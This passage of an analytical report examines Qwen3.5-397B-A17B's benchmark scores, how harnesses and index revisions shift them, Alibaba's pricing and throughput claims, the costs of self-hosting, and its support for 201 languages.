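| MCP-Mark | Work through connected services such as GitHub | 57.5 | 42.3 | 53.9 | 46.1 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from past bug fixes in open-source software. The model receives a project's code from before the fix, along with the original bug report, and has to find the cause and edit the code. The project's tests then run automatically. Tests that the bug had broken must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. Qwen3.5's 0.2-point lead over Gemini amounts to one task, while Opus 4.5 solved about 22 more tasks than Qwen3.5.

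Terminal Bench 2 tests how well a model does jobs from a command line, such as compiling a program or configuring a server. Many of these jobs require a long series of commands in which an early mistake spoils everything after it. Qwen3.5 came last of the four models, 1.5 points behind GPT-5.2 and 6.8 behind Opus 4.5. Its score was still one of Alibaba's largest advances, up from 22.5 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

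TAU2-Bench tests Qwen3.5 as a customer service agent, with another language model playing the customer. If the customer asks to move a flight, for example, Qwen3.5 has to look up the booking, check whether the airline's policy allows the change, and make the change only if it does. It gets no credit if the booking ends up wrong, even if it was polite. Alibaba corrected the airline part of the test with fixes from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.5 and applied them to every model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores may differ from those on the original test.

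No model dominates the agent tests. GPT-5.2 led on DeepPlanning, Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark, but came last on BFCL-V4 and VITA-Bench. Opus 4.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Because the results are so uneven, a developer choosing a model for one kind of work would learn more from the test closest to that work than from an average of all ten.

### How a harness changes a coding score

A score on an agent test depends on both the model and its harness. The harness supplies the tools, determines how much of the history the model can see, and may stop it after a certain number of steps. Alibaba doesn't specify a harness for the four coding tests in its notes on the results.

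The US models' results show the size of the effect. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a new run in which the maintainers of SWE-bench gave every model the same small harness. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 72.8, compared with 80.9 and 80.0 in Alibaba's table.

Qwen3.5's score of 76.4 on SWE-bench Verified is 0.4 points behind Opus 4.5 and 3.6 ahead of GPT-5.2 by the maintainers' figures, but 4.5 and 3.6 points behind them by the other set of figures. The comparison with the maintainers' figures is unfair to the US models because Alibaba chose the harness for Qwen3.5's score. Differences of three or four points between models on this benchmark are no larger than the effect of changing the harness.

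### Two scores on BrowseComp

Alibaba was more open about BrowseComp, for which it published two scores from the same weights. The benchmark's questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the title of a paper that meets half a dozen odd conditions. A model may have to open dozens of web pages to find one. If each page takes 10,000 tokens, 26 pages fill a 262,144-token context window, and the harness has to remove something before the search can continue.

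Alibaba tried two ways of doing this:

- **Context folding** removes old results and keeps the rest. Once the text returned by tools reaches a set length, the harness deletes the earliest results, while the model's own messages remain. The model can still see that it searched for a certain name, but not the page it found. Qwen3.5 scored 69.0.
- **Discard-all** removes the whole history of tool use when the context grows too long. The model returns to the original question and starts searching again with an almost empty window. Qwen3.5 scored 78.6.

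Alibaba took the second method from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 and did not explain why it did better. One likely explanation is that it frees the model from false leads. If the model concludes early on that the author it is searching for is French, its old messages may keep steering it towards French authors even after the evidence has gone. A restart is also somewhat like a second attempt, which helps when a correct answer is easy to recognize.

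Switching from folding to discard-all raised Qwen3.5's score by 9.6 points, far more than most of the differences between models in Alibaba's table. Its lead over Opus 4.5 grew from 1.2 points to 10.8. Alibaba does not say how the US models managed their context, so the larger lead may come mostly from the harness. The fairest comparison is with Kimi K2.5, which also used discard-all and scored 74.9, 3.7 points below Qwen3.5.

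Alibaba ran WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, without context management. Qwen3.5 scored 74.0, placing third behind GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

### Expert questions with tools

The same caution applies to HLE. Without tools, Qwen3.5 came last of the six models in this table. With them, it beat all three US models, though Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored higher:

| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools | Gain |
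|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 | 45.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 49.8 | 19.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 48.3 | 19.6 |

All three Chinese models gained about 20 points from tools, while all three US models gained 13 or less. Chinese developers may have trained their models more heavily to search, and models with less stored knowledge have more to gain from search. The clear split by country also suggests that the test set-ups differed. Most of HLE's questions are public, so a model that can search the web may find pages that discuss them, and Alibaba does not mention blocking such pages in its notes.

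The score with tools is more useful to readers who will give the model a search tool, but it is poor evidence that Qwen3.5 reasons better than Gemini 3 Pro.

### Artificial Analysis's tests in launch week

Artificial Analysis published its own results on 17 February 2026, the day after the release. Its Intelligence Index combined ten tests of agent work, coding, science and general ability. The firm had revised the index in January and, according to VentureBeat, removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which AI companies had long used in their marketing. Alibaba's launch table still included two of these tests and a newer edition of the third.

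Qwen3.5 scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article about the January revision from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the US models' scores on the same version.

| Model | Intelligence Index, version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| GLM-5 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 |
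| Qwen3-235B | 29 |

Among open-weight models, Qwen3.5 came third, behind two larger models, GLM-5 from Zhipu and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters for each token and Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion, compared with Qwen3.5's 17 billion. Artificial Analysis found no higher-scoring model with so few active parameters.

Artificial Analysis's ranking matches Alibaba's table, in which Qwen3.5 is usually a few points behind the US models. The two also agree on where Qwen3.5 improved most. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it scored 27 percentage points higher than Qwen3-235B on a hard set of command-line tasks, 28 higher on IFBench and 12 higher on HLE.

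The largest advance was in office work. In GDPval-AA, models prepare presentations, analyses and other documents, and a judge compares their work in pairs. The results become Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Qwen3.5 had a rating of 1,221 and Qwen3-235B had 860, a difference of 361. On the usual Elo scale, a judge would prefer Qwen3.5's work about 89 per cent of the time.

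Qwen3.5 generated about 86 million tokens to complete the index, 80 million of them for reasoning. Its predecessor, Qwen3-235B, generated 63 million, so some of the new model's improvement came from writing more. The two closest open rivals, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, wrote 89 million and 110 million tokens.

### Why it scored −32 on factual knowledge

Qwen3.5's weakest result in these tests was a score of −32 on AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis adds a point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines to answer, so a model that declined every question would score 0.

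Two measurements account for that figure. The first is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The second is the hallucination rate, which is how often it answers when it should have admitted that it did not know. If a is accuracy in per cent and h is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

index = a − h(100 − a)

Qwen3.5 had an accuracy of 30 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, which gives 30 − 0.88 × 70 = −31.6. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 30 correctly and about 62 wrongly, and declined about 8.

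Qwen3-235B had scored −48, with an accuracy of 22 per cent and a hallucination rate of 90 per cent. With an accuracy of 30 per cent and the same hallucination rate, Qwen3.5 would have scored −33. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from higher accuracy rather than from a lower hallucination rate.

Two other open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, scored −11 and −1, so open weights alone do not explain the problem. The questions are deliberately hard, and people who ask about common subjects will see far fewer errors than these figures suggest. But a model that almost never declines to answer is risky for work in which a confident wrong answer does more harm than no answer, and users cannot tell whether an answer is correct just because the model gave one.

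Results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also cast doubt on the gain in knowledge. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists a score of 25 per cent for the hosted version on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. An open-weight Alibaba model from July 2025, probably the same Qwen3-235B, scored 40 per cent. The two testers used different questions, and neither result settles whether Qwen3.5 knows more overall.

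### Fresh coding problems

The full SWE-bench collection has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, and more than a third come from the web framework Django. The repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training. SWE-rebench (2026) reduces this risk by collecting new tasks each month. Its February set had 57 tasks from 46 projects, all from the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5.

SWE-rebench tested the successors to Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on this set, but not those two models themselves. The table shows the average share of tasks each model solved and the share it solved at least once in five attempts. The last column repeats the SWE-bench Verified scores from Alibaba's table.

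| Model | Average solved | Solved at least once | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3 | 70.2 | not given |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 64.4 | 73.7 | 80.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.8 | 70.2 | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3 | 75.4 | not given |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.9 | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.9 | 64.9 | not given |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 76.8 |

Qwen3.5 came eleventh. It trailed GPT-5.2 by 4.5 points, close to the 3.6-point gap in Alibaba's table. The three models with scores on both sets of tasks all did worse on the new ones: GPT-5.2 by 15.6 points, Qwen3.5 by 16.5 and Kimi K2.5 by 18.3. If Alibaba had trained its model on the answers to SWE-bench Verified and its rivals had not, Qwen3.5 should have dropped much further than the other two. The similar drops are the best evidence that Qwen3.5's coding scores reflect real ability.

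The set is small, however. Each task counts for 1.75 points, so the gap between Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.2 is two or three tasks. SWE-rebench reports standard errors, which measure how much the averages vary between runs, of 1.64 and 1.85 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 2.5 points, and the gap is 1.8 times that. GPT-5.2 was probably better on these tasks, but another month's set could reverse the order.

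Qwen3.5 solved 41 of the 57 tasks at least once, one fewer than GPT-5.2 and one more than Opus 4.6. It could find most of the same solutions as the leading models, but less reliably. It also processed nearly 3 million tokens per task, about three times as many as GPT-5.2.

### A simulated business and human votes

Qwen3.5-Plus scored 147 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It ranked 13th of the 158 models Epoch AI tracked at the time of release. GLM-5 had the same score, whereas Artificial Analysis found an overall difference between the two.

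Epoch AI measured 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while Alibaba reported 88.4 on its version of the test. Differences in prompts could easily produce a gap of that size. Alibaba's claims for its agents are harder to reconcile with the result on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Qwen3.5-Plus ended with $1 and GLM-5 with $4,432. A single simulation cannot outweigh six agent benchmarks, but it runs far longer than most of them, and Alibaba's launch results include no comparable test.

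Alibaba's table doesn't include human preference votes, which the website Arena collects. Users there type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In March 2026, CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* listed Qwen3.5 among the top 26 models for text, code and vision, and called it the best all-rounder with open weights. GLM-5 ranked higher for code, at eighth. GLM-5 scored 1,436 and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 1,399 in a later rating for coding prompts that Epoch AI reproduces. By the Elo formula, voters would choose GLM-5's answer about 55 per cent of the time.

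People vote for answers they like, and they cannot always check whether an answer is correct. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 3 Pro 24th, Opus 4.5 47th and GPT-5.2 108th, with the last two at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 had ranked first of the three on Artificial Analysis's index. Qwen3.5's good result in March is therefore evidence that people enjoyed using it, but much weaker evidence of how well it handles difficult work.

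### Why the index fell from 45 to 18

Artificial Analysis's website showed much lower scores for Qwen3.5 later in 2026, although the model's weights had not changed. The firm had replaced the tests with harder ones because the best models were running out of room to improve on the old ones.

| Version of the index | Date (2026) | Qwen3.5 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | February | 45 | not yet released |
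| 4.1.1 | August | 34 | 63 |
| 4.3.2 | September | 18 | 51 |

In June, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests with harder versions and gave agent tasks more weight. Command-line tasks became harder, and a simulation of customer service at a bank replaced one at a telephone company. The firm also removed a test. By August, it no longer included IFBench, on which Qwen3.5 had beaten all three US models in Alibaba's results.

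A patch in August changed the model that grades some of the answers. Artificial Analysis says this moved most scores by less than a point, so the new grader cannot explain an 11-point drop.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because the leading models had nearly mastered it. The company added two tests of office work, one with private questions and one that requires reasoning over 4,592 pages of PDF documents. Later that month, it added another, harder set of command-line tasks and a private test of automating business processes. Tests with private questions or answers then made up 45 per cent of the index. Private tests are harder to game because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

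Removing an easy test lowers an average even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model averages 45 on ten equally weighted tests and scores 88 on one of them. Without that test, its average falls to about 40. Artificial Analysis weights its tests unequally, but the effect is similar, and Qwen3.5 had some of its highest scores on the tests it removed.

In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, Qwen3.5 scores 18 with reasoning and 21 without it. The 21 is probably an estimate, since it would be odd if reasoning made the model worse, and the firm uses estimates for some models and lists no token counts or costs for the mode without reasoning.

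The harder tests also lowered Opus 5's score, by 12 points between August and September, but Qwen3.5's fell by 16, which took it from 54 per cent of Opus 5's score to 35 per cent. The original index had therefore made Qwen3.5 look closer to the strongest models than it is on long and realistic work. Qwen3.5's age explains part of the gap, since Anthropic released Opus 5 five months later, in July.

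### Its position in December 2026

The index has changed again since September, so a score of 18 from then cannot be compared with scores on the current version. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists version 5.0.2, with nine tests. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, says version 5.0 gives four categories equal weight and adds a coding test, FrontierCode 2.0.

Epoch AI's index keeps one scale, so scores from different dates are comparable. Qwen3.5-Plus still has a score of 147, but by November it had fallen from 13th place to 83rd out of 242 models, tied with seven others. The top model had 173.

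SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful for comparing the best models. The best score in Alibaba's February table was 80.9 per cent. On 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4, and Vals AI has since archived the test.

Newer models have also overtaken the US models in that table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking in late November with a rating of 1,527, and newer models from Google, Anthropic and Meta filled most of the places behind it. Even Opus 5, which led Artificial Analysis's index in August, had fallen to 15th on one of the firm's agent rankings.

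The most direct replacement for Qwen3.5 was Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 27B. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"* that it had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the 397B model had 34. The newer model has about a fifteenth as many parameters but uses more of them for each token. The hosting company Doubleword withdrew Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 30 October and advised customers to switch to Qwen3.8 27B.

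## What does it cost to use, and do the claimed savings hold?

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B costs far less per token than the US models it competed with in February 2026, but Alibaba's claimed savings depend on what the model is compared with. Launch-week reports described it as 60 per cent cheaper than its predecessor, eight times better at large workloads and one eighteenth of the price of Gemini 3 Pro. The 60 per cent figure probably began as a saving in memory, and the eightfold gain is in speed. The Gemini comparison held only at Alibaba's mainland China prices.

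### API prices

Alibaba charges separately for input tokens and output tokens, and the model's reasoning counts as output. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026) gives these prices for launch day, in US dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second:

| Model | Length of the input | International | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Up to 128K tokens | 0.40 / 2.40 | 0.115 / 0.688 |
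| Qwen3.5-Plus | 128K to 256K | 0.40 / 2.40 | 0.287 / 1.72 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 256K to 1M | 1.20 / 7.20 | 0.573 / 3.44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Up to 128K | 0.60 / 3.60 | 0.172 / 1.032 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 128K to 256K | 0.60 / 3.60 | 0.43 / 2.58 |

The length of the input sets the rate for the whole request. At the international price, a 250,000-token document cost $0.10 to send to Plus, while a 300,000-token document cost $0.36.

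The open model costs 1.5 times as much as Plus in every row, although Plus has the longer context window. Alibaba doesn't explain why, but it may want to steer customers towards Plus, which other companies cannot host.

Alibaba Cloud has since cut some prices for Plus. By December 2026, it charged customers in its Virginia and Frankfurt regions the same as those in Beijing. Short requests in all three regions cost 0.8 yuan for input and 4.8 yuan for output, about 71 per cent below Virginia's launch price. In Singapore, it kept the launch price for inputs up to 256K tokens but cut the price of longer ones by more than half.

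Agents can save much more through caching. An agent usually resends its whole history at every step, and Alibaba charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has already stored. Sending the same 100,000 tokens 50 times would cost $2.00 at the full Singapore input rate and about $0.25 with caching, including the charge for storing the text.

### "60 per cent cheaper"

News reports disagree about what fell by 60 per cent. In the Reuters report *Alibaba unveils new Qwen3.5 model for ‘agentic AI era’*, Baptista wrote that Alibaba called the model 60 per cent cheaper to use than its "immediate predecessor". eWeek's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.5 AI Model With 60% Lower Costs, 8x Throughput* (2026) describes the model as "cheaper to run", which refers to the operator's costs, not the customer's price. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases flagship Qwen3.5 model ahead of Chinese New Year*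 (2026), the model needs 60 per cent less memory to deploy. In its English press release, Alibaba claimed only a "significant reduction in deployment expenses" compared with Qwen3-Max.

Memory is the likeliest origin, because the arithmetic fits. Qwen3-Max has slightly more than a trillion parameters, and

1 − 397/1,000 ≈ 60 per cent

The new model needs 69 per cent more memory for its weights than Qwen3-235B, so it can save memory only when compared with Qwen3-Max. Memory is only part of the running cost, so using 60 per cent less of it does not guarantee a 60 per cent lower bill.

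Alibaba's price list allows a separate check. The table shows how the launch prices compared with those of older Alibaba models in thinking mode, for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Comparison | International input | International output | Mainland input | Mainland output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen3-Max | −67% | −60% | −68% | −52% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus with the older Qwen-Plus | 0 | −40% | 0 | −40% |
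| Open 397B model with Qwen3-235B | +161% | +57% | −40% | −64% |

Customers who switched from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.5-Plus did save roughly 60 per cent. They saved more on longer inputs, because the price of Qwen3-Max starts to rise at 32,000 tokens. On a 100,000-token input, customers paying international prices saved 83 per cent on input and 80 per cent on output.

Customers outside China who moved from the hosted Qwen3-235B to its direct successor paid more per token. Qwen3.5-Plus also costs $2.40 per million output tokens with or without reasoning, twice the $1.20 that the older Qwen-Plus cost for answers without reasoning.

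### Eight times better on large workloads

The eightfold claim is about decoding throughput, the number of tokens a system generates per second across all its users. Alibaba Cloud reports throughput for texts of 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, and The Decoder describes a chart that sets all three models against Qwen3-Max:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1.0 | 1.0 |
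| Qwen3-235B | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 8.6 | 19.0 |

The "eight times" figure is almost certainly 8.6 rounded down, so the baseline is again Qwen3-Max. Alibaba puts the gain over Qwen3-235B at 3.5 times for the shorter texts and 7.2 times for the longer ones.

Higher throughput lets one server handle more people, but it does not mean that each person gets an answer 8.6 or 19 times sooner, as the phrase "19 times faster" in several news reports might suggest. Alibaba has not published the chip type, number of simultaneous users or numerical precision behind these figures. Outsiders could repeat the comparison with Qwen3-235B, but not the one with Qwen3-Max, because its weights are closed.

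### Why the advantage grows with length

Reading the KV cache takes longer as the text grows, while reading the active parameters takes the same time at any length. Qwen3.5's cache is about a quarter of the size it would be with full attention in every layer. This saving matters most when reading the cache takes up most of the time.

Suppose a server spends 10 milliseconds per token on work that does not depend on text length. If every layer uses full attention, reading caches adds 2 milliseconds at 32,000 tokens and 16 milliseconds at 256,000. A cache a quarter of the size cuts those times to 0.5 and 4 milliseconds. The total then falls from 12 to 10.5 milliseconds at 32,000 tokens, which raises throughput by 14 per cent, and from 26 to 14 milliseconds at 256,000, which raises it by 86 per cent.

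Smaller caches also let more long conversations fit in memory at once, so the server can read a set of parameters once and use it for several users.

Alibaba's figures support this explanation. Qwen3-235B is much smaller than Qwen3-Max but uses full attention in every layer, and its advantage over Qwen3-Max hardly changed with context length. Qwen3.5's advantage more than doubled, which a smaller network alone would not produce.

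### Speeds that outsiders measured

The speed advantage is smaller for users of the hosted open model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 86 tokens per second for Qwen3.5 with reasoning, compared with 53 to 57 for Claude Opus 5. These speeds are for a single request and depend on the host as well as the model.

Operators can serve each user faster, but each chip then processes fewer tokens in total, at a higher cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Chip comparison* reports tests on recorded agent tasks with 8-bit weights. NVIDIA's B200 processed 34,902 tokens per second per chip at the slowest of three per-user speeds. When each user received 278 tokens per second, the chip's total fell to 9,469, and the cost per million tokens rose from $0.014 to $0.051. These totals include input tokens, many of them probably repeated history that the software can cache, so they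 are a poor guide to the cost of generating new text.

Speed depends on software almost as much as on the chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, software updates and splitting the model differently across chips raised peak throughput on AMD's MI355X from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second per chip between February and May. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* describes an open-source program, TokenSpeed, that reached 580 tokens per second on B200 chips, presumably for a single user. These tests show that Qwen3.5 can run fast, but they don't confirm Alibaba's speed ratios because none of them included Qwen3-Max or Qwen3-235B.

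### One eighteenth of Gemini 3 Pro's price

Caixin bases this claim on a price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which Alibaba charged for input to Qwen3.5-Plus in mainland China, and only for requests of up to 128K tokens. Google charged $2.00 per million input tokens for Gemini 3 Pro. That is 17.4 times Alibaba's price using Alibaba's own dollar equivalent of $0.115, or exactly 18 times at an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

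The claim is therefore correct for one region and for short requests. For customers elsewhere, the ratio at launch was

2.00 / 0.40 = 5

Google doubles its input price above 200,000 tokens, and Alibaba raises its own prices at different points, so the ratio varies with length. This table shows how many times as much Gemini 3 Pro cost, for input and then for output:

| Length of the input | Qwen3.5-Plus, international | Qwen3.5-Plus, mainland China |
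|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 5.0 / 5.0 | 17.4 / 17.4 |
| 150,000 tokens | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| 220,000 tokens | 10.0 / 7.5 | 13.9 / 10.5 |
| 500,000 tokens | 3.3 / 2.5 | 7.0 / 5.2 |

A short request to Gemini 3 Pro cost 3.3 times as much as one to the open model at its international price. The later price cut in Virginia and Frankfurt made the price ratio of about 17 available to customers outside China too, but by then Gemini 3 Pro was no longer Google's best model.

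### The bill for a benchmark

A price per token becomes a cost only when multiplied by the number of tokens. At $3.60 per million, the 86 million output tokens that Qwen3.5 generated for Artificial Analysis's February index cost

86 × 3.60 = $309.60

before the cost of input. The same output would have cost $206 at the international price of Plus.

At the international price of $2.30 per million tokens, Qwen3-235B's 63 million output tokens cost about $145, less than half as much as the output of its larger successor, Qwen3.5. In mainland China, Qwen3.5's output was cheaper, at $89 compared with $181 for Qwen3-235B.

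In Artificial Analysis's February comparison of intelligence and cost, few models scored higher than Qwen3.5 for the same money.

### Cost per task and success

By September, the firm had moved to harder tests and was publishing an average cost per task. Artificial Analysis compared Qwen3.5 with the newer Claude Opus 5, which lets users choose how much effort it puts into a task:

| Model | Cost per task | Intelligence Index |
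|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, with reasoning | $0.47 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | $1.10 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium effort | $2.19 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | $3.61 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | $4.88 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | $5.86 | 51 |

Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, about seven to eight times as much as the open Qwen model. At low effort, however, Opus 5 costs only 2.3 times as much per task because it uses fewer tokens. Running the whole index with Qwen3.5 cost $941. Its 95 million output tokens account for about $342 of that, so most of the bill probably came from input. This is expected with agents, which repeatedly process their earlier history again as input.

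The index combines several kinds of score and is not a success rate, but treating it as one gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose Qwen3.5 completes 18 per cent of tasks and Opus 5 at low effort completes 39 per cent, and a user repeats each task until it succeeds. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

Qwen3.5: 0.47 / 0.18 = $2.61

Opus 5, low effort: 1.10 / 0.39 = $2.82

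Qwen3.5 is slightly cheaper on these assumptions, but someone also has to check every attempt. If each check costs more than about seven cents, which pays for a few seconds of an employee's time, Opus 5 becomes cheaper.

Repeated attempts also help less than the calculation assumes. Qwen3.5 solved 59.9 per cent of SWE-rebench's coding tasks with one try and 71.9 per cent with five. Five tries would have solved about 99 per cent if every task had been equally hard and each try independent, but a task that a model fails once is often one it cannot do.

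Qwen3.5's low price therefore matters most for work that it nearly always gets right or that a program can check, such as pulling fields out of invoices. For hard office work, Opus 5 at low effort looked like better value by September.

### What self-hosting requires

The model's 397 billion parameters take up 794 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, close to the 807-gigabyte download. Qwen's sample commands are written for eight graphics processors, and a version of the model card for Dell customers lists a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. Eight H200s have about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 320 for caches and working space.

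Users without enough memory to run the model can reduce the context window, but Qwen advises keeping at least 128K tokens because the model needs the space for reasoning. Users who need only text can also save memory by leaving out the vision encoder.

Quantization cuts the requirement further, at some risk to quality:

| Version | Size of the weights | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Original download | 807 GB | 16 |
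| Largest Unsloth version, labelled 8-bit | 462 GB | 9.3 |
| 4-bit weights, by calculation | 199 GB | 4 |
| Smallest Unsloth version, labelled 1-bit | 94.2 GB | 1.9 |

The two Unsloth sizes come from Willison. Dividing them by the parameter count gives a higher average number of bits per parameter than the labels indicate, because such versions usually keep some sensitive parameters at higher precision.

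According to VentureBeat, running a quantized version takes about 256 gigabytes of memory, or 512 for comfortable use. A 4-bit version fits in 256 gigabytes with some room for context. It can run at a usable speed for one person because each token uses only 17 billion parameters, or 8.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A machine that reads 400 gigabytes per second from memory could generate at most about 47 tokens per second without multi-token prediction.

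### When a private server beats the API

A server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so self-hosting pays only above a certain volume:

break-even tokens per month = monthly cost of the server / API price per token

Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) gives average rental prices of $4.71 an hour for an MI355X and $7.80 for a B200. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) dates those prices to 10 July and notes that they fluctuate. At the quoted rate, renting eight MI355X chips for a 730-hour month costs about $27,500.

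The API price depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. The calculation below assumes no caching and eight input tokens per output token, the ratio used in SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on MI355X*. The best configuration in those tests processed 24,512 tokens per second per chip, or about 515 billion a month on eight chips.

| API that the server replaces | Average price per million tokens | Break-even per month | Share of the measured peak |
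|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, international | $0.93 | 29 billion tokens | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Singapore | $0.62 | 44 billion | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Virginia, December 2026 | $0.18 | 154 billion | 30% |

Using B200 chips at the higher rent raises every break-even volume by about two-thirds. At SWE-rebench's figure of nearly 3 million tokens per coding task, 29 billion tokens a month is very roughly 10,000 such tasks. A company with a few dozen occasional users will use far fewer tokens than that.

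Real servers also fall well short of the peak. SemiAnalysis reached that peak with the best of many configurations, some of which used 4-bit weights or several servers. If all the work arrives during a 50-hour week, the server must run more than three times faster in those hours than it would around the clock to reach the same monthly total. Staff, spare capacity and the API's discount for cached input all raise the break-even point.

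Buying the chips instead of renting them can lower the break-even volume. The formula is the same, but the rent is replaced by the purchase price spread over the machine's life, plus power, space and maintenance. If that total is half the rent, the break-even volume also halves. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving the model costs the largest cloud companies $0.067 per million tokens, at 50 tokens per second for each user. That is about a fourteenth of the open model's international price, but only operators with enough customers to keep the chips busy can achieve it.

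Such estimates depend heavily on the software version. Each rented MI355X has to average about 1,400 tokens per second to match the open model's API price, but SemiAnalysis's peak with the older February software was 1,300. If that peak also counts input tokens, a server rented at July's prices could not have broken even with the February software, however many users it had.

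## How well does it handle 201 languages and dialects?

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B works well in widely written languages and translates some rarer ones far better than its predecessor did. However, Alibaba has published no scores for individual languages, and the company's tests cover only a minority of the 201 languages and dialects it advertises. In an independent translation test, the model passed 89.5 per cent of the time with well-documented languages and 28 per cent of the time with chains of translations that included rarer ones. As an agent, it did much worse in Hindi and Japanese than in English.

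### What "support" means

Qwen3 supported 119 languages and dialects, so Alibaba added 82. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Alibaba’s Latest Open-Weight Qwen3.5 Enters a Crowded Field* gives 82 as the old total, probably by confusing the number added with the number Qwen3 supported.

In its press release, Alibaba names Hawaiian, Fijian and "Niger-Congo languages" among the additions. Niger-Congo is a family of more than a thousand languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, so the term doesn't identify which ones Alibaba added. Alibaba's *Our Approach* lists Swahili, Khmer, Lao, Nepali, Telugu, Bengali and Urdu among the supported languages. The launch announcement, press release and model card contain no full list and no definition of a dialect.

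Qwen claims support for 201 languages and dialects in the same words for this model and for its 4B model, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. "Support" therefore probably means that the training data included some text in each language, not that the model can reliably hold a conversation in it.

### How the tokenizer splits text

A tokenizer divides text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.5 uses byte-pair encoding, according to the *Qwen3_5Tokenizer* page from Keras, a machine-learning library. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. For example, it might join "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". It stops when the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

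Common English words get their own entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary early. Words from languages with less text in the training sample often stay split into fragments, and a larger vocabulary leaves room to join more of those fragments. The Swahili word "nyumba" (house) might take three tokens with a small vocabulary but only one with a larger vocabulary.

Alibaba enlarged the vocabulary from about 150,000 entries to about 250,000, which adds about 0.8 billion parameters to the model's input and output tables. A larger vocabulary can encode text in fewer tokens. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026), the tokenizer needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 50 of 204 languages with 65,536 entries, and in 170 with 262,144.

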